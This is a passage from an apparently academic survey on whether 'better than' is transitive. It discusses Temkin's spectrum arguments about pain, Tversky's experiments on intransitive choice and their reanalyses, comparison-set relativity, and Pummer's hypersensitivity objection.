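Temkin's increases in duration compound quickly, though each sounds modest. The table starts with two years of pain and uses 13.8 billion years as the age of the universe.

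| Each step multiplies duration by | Steps that fit into 80 years | Step at which the pain outlasts the present age of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 (reaching 64 years) | 33 |
| 3 | 3 (reaching 54 years) | 21 |
| 5 | 2 (reaching 50 years) | 15 |

Voorhoeve argues that we can have little confidence in judgments about lives much longer than our own. He cites the philosopher David Lewis, who held that someone remains the same person only while memories, values and aims connect the different stages of their life. A human who lived for many centuries might change so much that the person at the start would have no self-interested reason to care about the pain at the end. We could imagine beings with a more stable psychology, but we would be less sure what is good for them.

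Temkin replies that a series might need only a few steps. A man who is 5 feet 2 inches tall is very short and a man who is 6 feet 4 inches is very tall, yet only seven steps of two inches separate them. If seven small steps could also lead from torture to a mosquito bite, and the duration doubled at each step, the series would start with one year of torture and end with 128 years of mild discomfort. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin does not support the analogy between height and pain.

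It is also doubtful because, if the discomfort of a bite is less than 1/128 as intense as torture, at least one of the seven steps must cut the intensity by more than half. That step is not small, and doubling the duration at that step would not increase the total pain.

Starting with a shorter period of torture would leave room for more steps. One day of torture could double fourteen times and still last only about 45 years. But the shorter the torture, the less obvious it is that a lifetime of extra bites would be better. Fitting the series into a normal life therefore requires either larger steps or a less decisive comparison between the first and last cases.

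### Many people instead of many years

We can avoid long lives by spreading a harm over more people instead of more time. Kraut relates an example from Temkin's book. In one outcome, ten people have level eight depression, which makes them very seriously depressed about six days a week. In another, fifty people have level seven depression, which is slightly less severe and affects them five days a week. The second outcome seems worse. A third outcome, in which even more people have level six depression, seems worse still, and so on down to a huge number of people who feel "pretty down once a month". Yet most people would say that this last outcome is better than the first.

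If the number of people grows fivefold at each step, the group at level one has 781,250 members. Kraut suggests that anyone who thinks fifty people are too few could imagine a thousand or more instead. Multiplying by a hundred at each step would require a quadrillion people at level one, but any factor up to eighteen would keep that group smaller than the world's present population.

So the example doesn't need immortal people or astronomical populations. But it has the same trade-off as the shorter pain series, because with 781,250 people at the end, someone might reasonably be unsure whether ten cases of severe depression are worse. It also tests a different commitment, since a person who adds up pains within a single life may refuse to add up harms to different people, and would then reject the depression series at the first step.

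Kraut mentions a similar series about political freedom, in which each outcome restricts freedom slightly less than the one before, but for many more people. He worries that all these arguments feel contrived, since we rarely face a set of options with this structure. That is a good reason to doubt that cycles will often be a problem in practice. It is a weaker objection to using a spectrum as a test, because principles that contradict one another in an invented case cannot all be true.

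### Whether attention distorts the judgments

*Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity* (Voorhoeve 2007) offers a psychological explanation of the pain cycle. Voorhoeve thinks people use similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut in which they focus on how two options clearly differ and give too little weight to how they are alike. Two neighbouring pains are almost equally intense but differ greatly in duration, so people focus on duration and underrate the small difference in intensity.

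The two ends of the spectrum differ in both intensity and duration, but Voorhoeve expects people to focus mostly on the contrast between torture and a mosquito bite. He also cites studies of painful episodes in which people gave surprisingly little weight to duration unless something drew their attention to it. Duration would then count for less when people compare the ends than when they compare neighbouring cases, which could produce a cycle in their judgments even if badness itself is transitive.

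Temkin replied that Voorhoeve's view would commit him to rejecting at least one of the judgments about neighbouring pains, which Temkin finds deeply implausible. Temkin asks whether, on a scale where −597 is an extremely intense pain, Voorhoeve would really choose four years at −596 over two years at −597. Voorhoeve answers that the judgment about this step looks so secure only because the step is so small. Reducing the pain by one unit and doubling its duration each time would take 596 steps to reach −1, and by then the pain would last more than 10<sup>179</sup> years. A series short enough for us to judge would need larger steps, and it would be easier to believe that one of the judgments about them was mistaken.

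He does not say which judgment is mistaken, or even that it must be a comparison of neighbouring cases. If people underrate intensity when they compare neighbours, correcting the bias could lead them to reject one of the steps. If they underrate duration when they compare the ends of the spectrum, correcting that could lead them to accept that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture. The psychological explanation casts doubt on the set of judgments as a whole, but it does not show which correction is right.

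The studies on neglect of duration also fit Temkin's question imperfectly. He draws his audiences' attention to duration by telling them to bear in mind that the life might be very long, and they still choose the extra bite. They may be unable to grasp how long the life is, but that differs from ignoring its length.

### Tversky's gambles

Psychologists have tested for cycles in choices with much lower stakes. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. Suppose the first candidate has a score of 120 and six years of experience, the second has 123 and four years, and the third has 126 and two years. The employer prefers the first to the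 second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because of the score.

To see whether people really choose this way, Tversky designed five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

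He printed each prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to judge. He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose choices had suggested this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Since people do not always make the same choice from the same pair, he counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time.

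Six of the eight participants had intransitive preferences, and Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five of them. One participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but e over a 85 percent. Because Tversky had selected participants who seemed likely to violate transitivity, the experiment was evidence that stable cycles exist, but not that they are common.

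The pattern also depended on the size of the steps. Tversky gave another 36 students three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, six with a set that had larger differences in probability, and eight with a set that had smaller differences between prizes.

In another experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with different percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students whose early choices fitted the pattern, 15 out of 36. About 31 percent of their choices among three applicants were intransitive, compared with about 20 percent expected if their underlying preferences were transitive. None of the 15 had noticed that their choices were intransitive. When one student was shown his choices, he said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when Tversky explained the rule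 that would produce them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky thought that something similar happens outside the laboratory, and his example is a small spectrum argument that is less contrived than Temkin's. A buyer who intends to spend $2,089 on a basic car agrees to power steering, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, because each addition seems negligible beside the price of the car. After accepting every extra, the buyer owes $2,593 and may decide that the basic car was better.

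He also proved a more general result about people who compare options one attribute at a time, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the advantages and disadvantages. With three or more attributes, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if the importance of a difference is proportional to its size on every attribute. With two, importance must grow with size in the same way on both, apart from the choice of units. So if the importance of a difference in intensity grows faster than its size, but the importance of a difference in duration grows in proportion to its size, some of their preferences will be intransitive.

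People who choose in this way consider every difference, unlike the employer, who disregards small differences in IQ. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) develops models of both methods and shows that either can produce intransitive preferences. The method that weighs every difference is closer to what Temkin describes, because his audiences can notice the small reduction in intensity and judge that the longer duration outweighs it.

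Tversky doubted that such behaviour is necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options thoroughly takes effort, and a shortcut may serve someone well unless the options are designed to exploit it, as Tversky's were. A critic of Temkin could say the same about spectrum arguments. But this defence assumes that the shortcut approximates a true preference, and Temkin questions whether an outcome has a fixed value to approximate.

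### Cyclical preferences or changing ones

A person can appear to have cyclical preferences without ever having them. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) with a professor who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to her classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the places, from nearest to farthest, are A, B, C on Monday; B, C, A on Wednesday; and C, A, B on Friday. Across the three days, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Tversky's method would count this as a cycle, although her preferences are transitive every day.

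Regenwetter and colleagues therefore asked whether people's choices could have come from a changing mixture of transitive rankings. If so, for any three options, the proportion of times someone chooses x over y, plus the proportion for y over z, minus the proportion for x over z, cannot exceed 1. The professor's choices give exactly 1 (2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3). If someone chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time, the result is 1.1 (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7). That person cannot have had a transitive ranking every time, even though they seem more consistent than the professor.

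Tversky's participant who so often chose e over a also exceeded the limit. That student chose a over c 70 percent of the time, c over e 60 percent and a over e only 15 percent, which gives 1.15. But after accounting for chance variation in choices, Regenwetter and colleagues found that this student's results were compatible with transitive rankings. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

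They also reanalysed 107 datasets from other studies, each combining the choices of many people. Twelve exceeded the limits, but only four significantly, which is about as many as we would expect by chance.

In their own experiment, they recruited 18 students without screening them and repeated each choice 20 times. One set of gambles used Tversky's prizes adjusted for inflation, another used cash gambles with equal expected values, and the last offered rewards such as coffee, books and movie rentals. One student significantly violated the limits with both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with the other rewards. The test was reasonably sensitive. In simulations with the same number of choices, it detected about 77 percent of a wide range of possible violations.

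These results weaken Tversky's evidence for cycles, but they do not show that people's preferences are transitive. The professor's pattern of choices could also come from someone who always has the cyclical preference and makes a mistake a third of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data, but they consider their own model simpler.

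The result also depends on how we explain people's inconsistency. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum 2011), a comment on their paper, contrasts their approach with one on which a person has a single set of true preferences throughout a block of questions but sometimes makes errors. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani 2024) uses response times as well as choices to separate real preferences from noise, and concludes that a sizeable share of the violations of transitivity in two data sets reflects nontransitive preferences.

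### Judging each option as a whole

Recent experiments suggest that how options are presented affects how often people violate transitivity. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication, in which participants saw all the information about each choice on a single display. The analysis used the method that Regenwetter and colleagues had recommended and still found violations. But people varied widely, and they were much more likely to satisfy transitivity when the display made it easier to combine the information about each option into an overall impression.

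In *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes* (2023), a preprint with the same design, students violated transitivity more often when the display grouped information by attribute, with the two options' values side by side, than when it grouped information by option. This fits Tversky's 1969 suggestion that people are more likely to evaluate options separately when they see them one at a time.

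Temkin's questions encourage people to compare attributes because they describe one option by how it differs from the other, such as a pain that is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. To check whether the wording matters, we could describe each life on its own, ask people how bad it would be, and see whether their answers match their direct comparisons. The two might disagree at the step people are least sure of.

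Asking people to evaluate each life separately is not a neutral test, because someone who gives each life a single score cannot produce a cycle, whatever they think about torture and mosquito bites. If the Internal Aspects View is true, this method helps people ignore a distraction. If the Essentially Comparative View is true, the method leaves out factors that matter only when we compare two particular outcomes, and the ranking becomes transitive because those factors are missing.

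## Stating which alternatives each judgment depends on

Someone who finds a cycle in their judgments should first check whether they made all of them relative to the same comparison set (list of alternatives). A spectrum argument presents its cases two at a time, so each judgment is about which of two outcomes is better when they are the only options. On the Internal Aspects View, adding other options makes no difference to which of the two is better. On the Essentially Comparative View it can, and then three judgments that seem to form a cycle may each hold only relative to a different pair of options.

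Some familiar measures already depend on a comparison set. Bosco mentions the GRE, an admissions test that gives each candidate a percentile, which shows how their score ranks within a group of test-takers. A candidate who scores 165 in a strong year may have a lower percentile than one who scores 163 in a weak year. These results are consistent because a percentile has meaning only relative to a particular group, and the two candidates are ranked in different groups.

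### Three illnesses

The rescuer in Voorhoeve's example can cure one young person of a terminal illness, ten thousand people of a considerable impairment, or several billion of a very slight one. The rescuer's choices between pairs of groups seemed to form a cycle, and we cannot infer from them which group to help when all three are options. Aggregate Relevant Claims, the rule that adds up only those claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, does settle that three-way choice.

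To illustrate, suppose that a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be cured of the considerable impairment 10, and a claim to be cured of the very slight one 1. A claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. If there are three billion people in the largest group, the relevant claims add up as follows:

| Groups the rescuer can help | Terminal | Considerable | Very slight | Whom to help |
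|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal or considerable | 100 | 100,000 | – | The ten thousand |
| Considerable or very slight | – | 100,000 | 3 billion | The billions |
| Terminal or very slight | 100 | – | 0 | The one person |
| Any of the three | 100 | 100,000 | 0 | The ten thousand |

Whether the rescuer should help the ten thousand or the billions therefore depends on whether the rescuer could save the dying person, even though neither choice would save that person. Voorhoeve admits that this may seem curious, but he thinks it is reasonable if we should not depart too far from what matters most when we consider each person's claim separately. Curing the billions departs too far if the rescuer could have saved a life instead, but not if the considerable impairment is the most serious condition the rescuer could treat.

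The cycle disappears once we include the relevance of people's claims in the description of each option. From best to worst, the options are then:

1. Cure the very slight impairment, when those claims are relevant.
2. Cure the considerable impairment.
3. Cure the terminal illness.
4. Cure the very slight impairment, when those claims are irrelevant.

The first and last options on this list give the same treatment to the same people. Voorhoeve counts them as different alternatives because, on his rule, a claim's relevance is a reason to choose one way or the other.

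This solution applies to the ranking of outcomes only if the rescuer's choices show which outcome is better. If the rescuer saves the dying person out of respect, as Kamm suggests, there was no cycle of betterness to remove. For those who think the rescuer chooses the better outcome, Voorhoeve suggests that passing over a much stronger claim might itself make an outcome worse.

That suggestion oddly implies that one outcome can be worse than another even though everyone's life goes equally well in both. Suppose that in each of two outcomes billions of people are cured of a very slight impairment and one person dies, but a cure for the dying person was available only in the first. The suggestion implies that the first outcome is worse because the death was avoidable. Many people do find avoidable deaths worse, although part of what they feel may be anger at whoever chose not to use the cure.

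### Descriptions that remove any cycle

If we can describe options as finely as we like, we can remove any cycle, including one that rests on a mistake. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains the problem with an example from Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. If we treat cowardly and non-cowardly staying at home as different outcomes, his preferences form a transitive ranking, with the cowardly version last.

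Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. His preferences hardly seem rational, but the same method makes them transitive, with "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" ranked first and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" ranked last. We could do this with every cycle, so nobody could violate the requirement of transitivity.

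Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice passes this test because it makes staying at home worse. Filipović objects that we often cannot apply the test without already knowing which preferences are rational. Suppose Maurice decides against staying at home because he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to visit real ones. It is unclear whether feeling silly is enough to make this a different outcome, and if it is, why Herb's hatred is not. Filipović would rather stop redescribing outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity apply only in some domains.

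The relevance of claims is easier to defend than Herb's descriptions. The rule for which claims are relevant also determines what the rescuer should do when all three groups are available, and someone could reasonably disagree with that result. Each of Herb's descriptions mentions only one alternative, so he cannot use them to decide which shares to buy when all three are on sale. Voorhoeve also bases his disregard for very weak claims on respect for the separateness of persons, which is a reason independent of removing cycles.

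Such a reason is harder to find in the spectrum of pains. Only one person is involved, so there are no competing claims, and two years of torture seem to be the same experience whether the alternative is slightly milder torture or a monthly mosquito bite. Voorhoeve argues that people's intuitions about these pains are unreliable, rather than redescribing the pains.

### Handfield's weak and strong readings

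Handfield keeps the outcomes as they are and asks what the comparative view implies about the relation between them. On his weak reading, an outcome's own features do not give it a degree of goodness. On his strong reading, even the features of two outcomes taken together do not settle which is better. The strong reading entails the weak one, because if each outcome's features gave it a degree of goodness, comparing those degrees would settle which was better.

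Handfield invents the word "fleepish" to show that the weak reading is compatible with transitivity. One thing is more fleepish than another if and only if it is at least two inches taller. If three people are 70, 72 and 74 inches tall, the tallest is more fleepish than the middle one, who is more fleepish than the shortest, and the tallest is also more fleepish than the shortest. The relation is always transitive, because two gaps of at least two inches add up to at least four.

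Yet nobody has a degree of fleepishness. The person of 71 inches is neither more nor less fleepish than the people of 70 and 72 inches. This can't mean that all three have the same degree, because the person of 72 inches is more fleepish than the person of 70 inches. Handfield suggests that artistic achievement may work similarly. Tolstoy's works may be a greater achievement than Turgenev's, although neither writer's works are comparable with Tchaikovsky's music.

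A cycle does not require the strong reading either. Handfield's "ertnog" relation, which he defines by height and mass, can form a cycle even though the features of any two things determine which is more ertnog.

### Transitivity within a set and across sets

On the strong reading, we have not said anything definite when we call A better than B until we say what the alternatives are. Handfield therefore proposes that betterness relates two outcomes and a set: A is better than B, given that the available options are those in the set. There are then two principles that someone might have in mind when they say that betterness is transitive:

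- **Transitivity within a set.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, relative to the same set, then A is better than C relative to that set.
- **Transitivity across sets.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, relative to the same set, then A is better than C relative to any other set as well. Handfield calls this "super-transitivity".

The example of the three illnesses satisfies transitivity within a set. When all three options are available, helping the ten thousand is better than saving the dying person, which is better than helping the billions, and helping the ten thousand is better than helping the billions. Sets with only two options cannot violate the principle, because a violation requires three outcomes. But the example violates transitivity across sets, since helping the billions is better than helping the ten thousand when those are the only options.

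According to Handfield, Temkin has no argument that betterness violates transitivity within a set. Each judgment in a typical cycle concerns a different pair of options. These judgments conflict only with a principle that allows all three judgments to come from different sets. They do not violate super-transitivity, a narrower principle that takes its first two judgments from the same set.

Someone who expects transitivity to hold across sets should presumably expect the same of asymmetry, the principle that if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. Handfield doubts that asymmetry would hold. In the Mere Addition Paradox, Temkin judges A better than B, and B better than A+, when only the two outcomes being compared are available. He also suggests that in some versions A+ is better than A. Handfield knows of no place where Temkin says how the outcomes compare when all three are available.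 These three pairwise judgments form a cycle, and picking a single best outcome from the whole set reverses one judgment in any such cycle. If A is best, it is better than A+; if B is best, it is better than A; and if A+ is best, it is better than B.

We can avoid a reversal by denying that there is a single winner. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one alternative and loses to the other, but Bosco points out that relative to all three, none is better than another. Bosco also reports that Temkin reaches a similar verdict about Tom, Dick and Harry, in an example much like the one with Alan, Betty and Chico. The Narrow Person-Affecting View again ranks three outcomes in a cycle when we compare them in pairs. But when all three are available, each outcome harms one man by the same amount, so Temkin accepts that they are equally good.

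Handfield concludes that we must be careful not to combine judgments that depend on different sets of alternatives. He thinks this may be a serious limitation, but much less damaging than losing transitivity within a set. Transitivity within a set guarantees that at least one of the available options is no worse than any other.

Handfield's conclusion depends on which comparison set we should use. Suppose the right set for comparing A with B always contains just those two outcomes, even when C is also available. A cycle among the pairs would then be a cycle among the options we are choosing from. Handfield sets this possibility aside because the features of the two outcomes would settle how they compare, which does not fit the strong reading. That is a reason not to call the view comparative, but someone who holds it still faces a cycle. People can check whether they hold it by asking whether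 they would still judge A to be better than B if C were also available, and likewise for the other two pairs. If they would stand by all three judgments, different comparison sets do not explain the cycle.

### Whether comparative value requires incommensurability

The fleepish relation is transitive, but it leaves some pairs unranked. Handfield argues that anyone who accepts even the weak reading must accept either that some outcomes are incommensurable or that betterness is nontransitive.

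Suppose that neither is true, so that betterness ranks all outcomes in a single transitive order. We can then give each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. These numbers play the same role as degrees of goodness, and each belongs to a single outcome, so it is hard to see what someone who accepts the weak reading is denying. Handfield considers this argument highly suggestive but perhaps not decisive.

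One weakness is that an outcome can have a number that isn't due to its own features. Muñoz gives the example of ranking baseball teams by their wins against the others in their group. This ranking is transitive, and it is complete because teams with the same number of wins rank equally. But a team's number of wins depends on its opponents and could change if other teams joined the group. The teams therefore satisfy the weak reading, with wins in place of goodness, even though the ranking is complete and transitive.

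In the example of the three illnesses, we can score helping the ten thousand 3, saving the dying person 2, and helping the billions 1 when all three groups are available. When the dying person is beyond help, helping the billions must score higher than helping the ten thousand. No single set of scores fits both situations, although the ranking in each is complete and transitive. So value can depend on the alternatives even when no options are incommensurable and transitivity holds within each set.

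Handfield's argument assumes that a single ranking holds whatever the alternatives are, but the strong reading allows the ranking to change with the alternatives. The argument works better against someone who accepts only the weak reading. If the features of any two outcomes always settle which is better, and the resulting ranking is complete and transitive, then each outcome on any finite list has a fixed place in the ranking, which we can use as its score.

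We could also restore a single ranking by including relevance in each option's description, as Voorhoeve does. Handfield thinks this begs the question against the comparative view, because it makes facts about the alternatives part of the options themselves. Voorhoeve still regards the result as a form of the comparative view, since we cannot tell how good a distribution of well-being is without knowing what else was possible. They disagree mainly about how much to include in an outcome, and neither thinks the rescuer's choices refute transitivity.

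If we have to choose, Handfield would rather accept incommensurability than nontransitivity. Many philosophers already believe that some values are incommensurable. If value depends on how people respond to things, the limits of our minds may explain why some outcomes are unranked. He also thinks that people who cannot rank two options can protect themselves from many exploitative trades by keeping what they have. People with cyclical preferences would probably have to choose against their preferences to avoid such trades.

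### Whether transitivity still applies

Temkin often says that transitivity "fails, or fails to apply" across the outcomes in his examples. He uses the second phrase to answer people who save transitivity by describing options more finely. If helping the billions is not simply better or worse than helping the ten thousand, then "better than" does not hold between these two options as such. We cannot use a principle about that relation to rank them, and he calls the relation nontransitive for this reason too.

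Voorhoeve replies that transitivity does apply once we describe the options properly. Helping the ten thousand is better than saving the dying person, which is better than helping the billions when their claims are irrelevant. It follows that helping the ten thousand is better than helping the billions in that case, and that helping the billions is better when their claims are relevant than when they are not. This last comparison is unusual because no one could ever choose between the two, but Voorhoeve sees nothing incoherent in it.

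Both can be right, because they are talking about different lists. The four options that mention relevance have a single transitive ranking, but the three treatments do not. The question of which treatment is better has no answer unless the person asking says what else is possible.

Temkin also worries that finer descriptions make transitivity less useful. In a passage that Voorhoeve quotes, he suggests that transitivity matters mainly because it lets us find the best option by comparing alternatives two at a time, with each alternative staying the same throughout. This method can go wrong in the case of the three illnesses. If the rescuer judges each pair as if no other group were available, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons, as it did with the three cars.

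The method still works if the rescuer first checks the whole list to see which claims are relevant. Voorhoeve illustrates this with a spectrum of illnesses, each slightly less serious than the one before but affecting more people. Suppose that when the rescuer could save someone from death, only the claims in the first nine groups are relevant. The ninth group then beats the eighth, the eighth beats the seventh, and so on down to the first, which beats the tenth and every later group. By transitivity, the rescuer should help the ninth group.

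Voorhoeve concedes that this is more cumbersome than utilitarianism, under which one can compare the ten thousand with the billions without checking whether anyone is dying. It is even more cumbersome when people learn about their options one at a time. If a rescuer decides to help the billions and then discovers a cure for the terminal illness, the right choice is now to help the ten thousand, whom the rescuer had already rejected.

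### Choosing with goodness that depends on the set

If goodness depends on a set of alternatives, the usual advice to choose the best option is incomplete until we specify which set to use. The philosopher John Cusbert argues that the comparative view can preserve transitivity, but only by making goodness more complex than people usually suppose, which requires revising the link between goodness and decisions. He considers several revisions and thinks Temkin wavers between two of them. Bosco borrows Cusbert's term "pairwise normative theory" for a view on which the relevant set contains only the two outcomes being compared.

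A pairwise rule forbids any option that would be worse than another if those two were the only ones. When the rescuer could help any one of the three groups, this rule forbids helping any of them. A rule that judges every option relative to the whole set requires the rescuer to help the ten thousand. In the case of Tom, Dick and Harry, the pairwise rule forbids all three outcomes, while the whole-set rule permits any of them.

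Using the whole set avoids these dead ends, but people with different options will then rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose a charity can treat either the considerable or the very slight impairment, while a government can also treat the terminal illness. Helping the billions is the best outcome relative to the charity's options and the worst relative to the government's. Each can still decide what to do, but a spectator with no options does not know which ranking to use when deciding what to hope for. Temkin defines the better outcome as the one there is most reason to rank higher from an impartial perspective. Anyone who wants set-relative betterness to fit this definition would have to say which set an impartial spectator should use.

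## Choosing which judgment to give up when a cycle appears

Suppose someone reconsiders a spectrum of pains, this time with the whole series as the comparison set, and makes the same judgments. Each pain still seems worse than the one before it, and the last still seems much better than the first. Differences between comparison sets can no longer explain the cycle, so either one of the judgments is mistaken or "worse than" is not transitive.

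Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, sets out the conflict as four claims that cannot all be true:

- **Finite Spectrum.** A finite series of intensities leads from torture to a hangnail, with only a slight difference between neighbours.
- **Tradeoffs.** For any pain, a slightly less intense one would be worse if it lasted long enough.
- **Transitivity.** "Worse than" is transitive.
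- **No Hangnails for Torture.** No number of years with a hangnail would be worse than two years of torture.

Pummer finds each claim plausible by itself. The main responses all accept Finite Spectrum. Someone can accept that enough hangnails outweigh torture, reject Tradeoffs outright, explain its appeal by vagueness or incommensurability, or give up transitivity.

### Accepting that enough hangnails outweigh torture

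Additive aggregation implies this answer. If torture has an intensity of 1,000 and a hangnail an intensity of 1, two years of torture add up to 2,000 units, so a hangnail that lasts more than 2,000 years is worse.

This response keeps transitivity and every judgment about neighbouring pains. It gives up only one judgment, which concerns a length of time nobody has experienced, and there are independent reasons to distrust intuitions about such large numbers. Pummer adds that the conclusion is less absurd than the conclusions of puzzles about vague words. Anyone who calls a head with a single hair "not bald" has arguably misunderstood the word, whereas many people who understand "worse than" accept that enough hangnails would be worse than torture.

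But it is hard to accept the conclusion only for hangnails. Nebel describes a matching series of pleasures that starts with one year of ecstasy and, after the duration doubles 25 times, ends with about 34 million years of mild pleasure. Someone who adds up pains has little reason to deny that enough mild pleasure would be better than the ecstasy. When the benefits go to different people, the same reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit called this the Continuum Argument, which starts with a population of excellent lives and repeatedly makes the lives slightly worse and the population much larger. One could add up pains and pleasures within a life and refuse to add them across lives, but any cycles across lives would then need a different response.

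The conclusion also implies that a person who had to endure either two years of torture or a hangnail for long enough should choose the torture. Nebel is open to this possibility but finds it hard to accept.

### Denying that more time always makes up for milder pain

One of the two ways to reject Tradeoffs is to limit how bad a pain can become by lasting longer, as the capped model does for small benefits. At some step, extra time can then no longer make up for the drop in intensity.

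Pummer objects with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Imagine choosing between two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Die at once | Endure a hangnail for a very long time, then die |
| Second toss | Eat a candy bar, then die | Endure the hangnail for billions of times as long, then die |

Suppose the candy bar is worth one unit, the badness of a hangnail can never reach 1,000, and the shorter hangnail already has a badness of 999.9. Making it billions of times longer adds less than 0.1, so on these assumptions the second toss is better. But Pummer thinks it virtually undeniable that the first toss is better if the extension is long enough.

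The other way to reject Tradeoffs is to let a slight difference in intensity outweigh any difference in duration. At some point in the series, perhaps between intensities 400 and 399, some number of years at the higher intensity would be worse than any number at the lower one. Pummer calls this a kind of fanaticism about slight differences. He calls both approaches hypersensitive because they make badness depend far too much on small differences in intensity compared with differences in duration.

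Henrik Andersson defends a break of this kind in *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection he edited with Herlitz. He relies on a result from Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who call one kind of thing weakly inferior to another if some amount of it is worse than any amount of the other. Torture is weakly inferior to hangnails, for example, if two years of torture are worse than any number of years with a hangnail. If so, and if the ranking is complete and transitive, some pain in the series must be weakly inferior to the next one.

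To see why, take any pain between torture and a hangnail. If two years of torture are worse than any amount of this pain, torture is weakly inferior to it. Otherwise, some amount of this pain is at least as bad as the torture, and so is also worse than any number of hangnails, which makes this pain weakly inferior to a hangnail. Either way, there is a break in a shorter part of the series, and repeating the argument narrows the break down to two neighbours.

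Andersson explains the break by a difference in kind. Torture and a mosquito bite feel different in a way that intensity doesn't fully capture, and this difference must arise somewhere between them. Temkin grants that pains can differ in kind but thinks the point is a distraction. Wherever the change is supposed to occur, the pains on either side are far more like each other than like torture or a mosquito bite, so a long enough increase in duration should still matter more. Andersson replies that small changes can have large effects, just as a pinch of cilantro ruins a good dinner for some people. But the cilantro makes the dinner taste very different, whereas neighbouring pains feel almost the same. If a pain is bad because of how it feels, the break is harder to explain.

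### Why giving up transitivity does not remove the break

Pummer shows that giving up transitivity does not avoid hypersensitivity. Without transitivity, Tradeoffs could hold at every step, but hypersensitivity returns when we compare each intensity with two years of torture instead of with its neighbour.

Three years of torture are worse than two, but most people think no number of years with a hangnail would be worse than two years of torture. So somewhere along the series there must be two neighboring pains whose intensities differ by a barely perceptible amount, where enough years of the stronger pain would be worse than two years of torture but no number of years of the weaker one would be.

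This reasoning does not use transitivity, so anyone who accepts Finite Spectrum and denies that hangnails can outweigh torture must accept a break of this sort. Those who keep Tradeoffs can avoid a break when comparing neighbouring pains with each other, but not when comparing each of them with the torture.

Pummer finds this combination implausible. If extra time can make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare two neighbouring pains, it should also do so when we compare each of them with a third pain. This principle, which Pummer calls Tradeoffs Consistency, gives us a reason, apart from transitivity, to doubt that Finite Spectrum, Tradeoffs and No Hangnails for Torture are all true. He concludes that their conflict with transitivity is at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. He does not say which of the three claims is false, and describes every available position as dreadfully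 counterintuitive.

One objection is that Tradeoffs Consistency seems plausible only because transitivity does. Transitivity does entail it. If the milder, longer pain is worse than its neighbour, and the neighbour is worse than the torture, then the milder pain is worse than the torture too. But Tradeoffs Consistency does not entail transitivity, because it covers only cases in which the two neighbours are nearly equal in intensity. Pummer thinks many people would accept it even if they doubted transitivity in general, because it requires treating like cases alike.

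Someone who accepts the Essentially Comparative View could instead say that duration counts for less when the compared pains differ greatly in intensity. Pummer replies that Temkin defends this view and still finds transitivity plausible, so the view should not make Tradeoffs Consistency implausible either. This shows that Tradeoffs Consistency keeps some appeal, though not how much. A more direct answer is that a gradual shift in the importance of duration doesn't explain why, at one barely perceptible step, no amount of duration is enough.

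### Appealing to vagueness

A break is easier to believe in if it has no exact location. Nobody becomes tall by growing one millimetre, yet some people are tall and others are not. Sorites arguments rely on this, taking many tiny steps from a clear case to an absurd conclusion. Thomas argues that some spectrum arguments fail for the same reason sorites arguments do.

Thomas defines a relation between pleasures to demonstrate this. For a pleasure to outdo a second one, it must meet two conditions: it contains no less ecstatic time than the second, and its intensity, added up over its whole length, is greater. Take a scale on which 10 is barely noticeable and 110 is clearly ecstatic, and compare an hour at 80 with two hours at 79. The totals are 80 and 158. There are three possibilities:

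- If both intensities are ecstatic, the longer pleasure is ecstatic for two hours instead of one, so it outdoes the shorter.
- If neither is ecstatic, both are ecstatic for no time at all, and the longer pleasure again outdoes the shorter because its total is greater.
- If 80 is ecstatic and 79 is not, the longer pleasure does not outdo the shorter, and making it longer still would not help.

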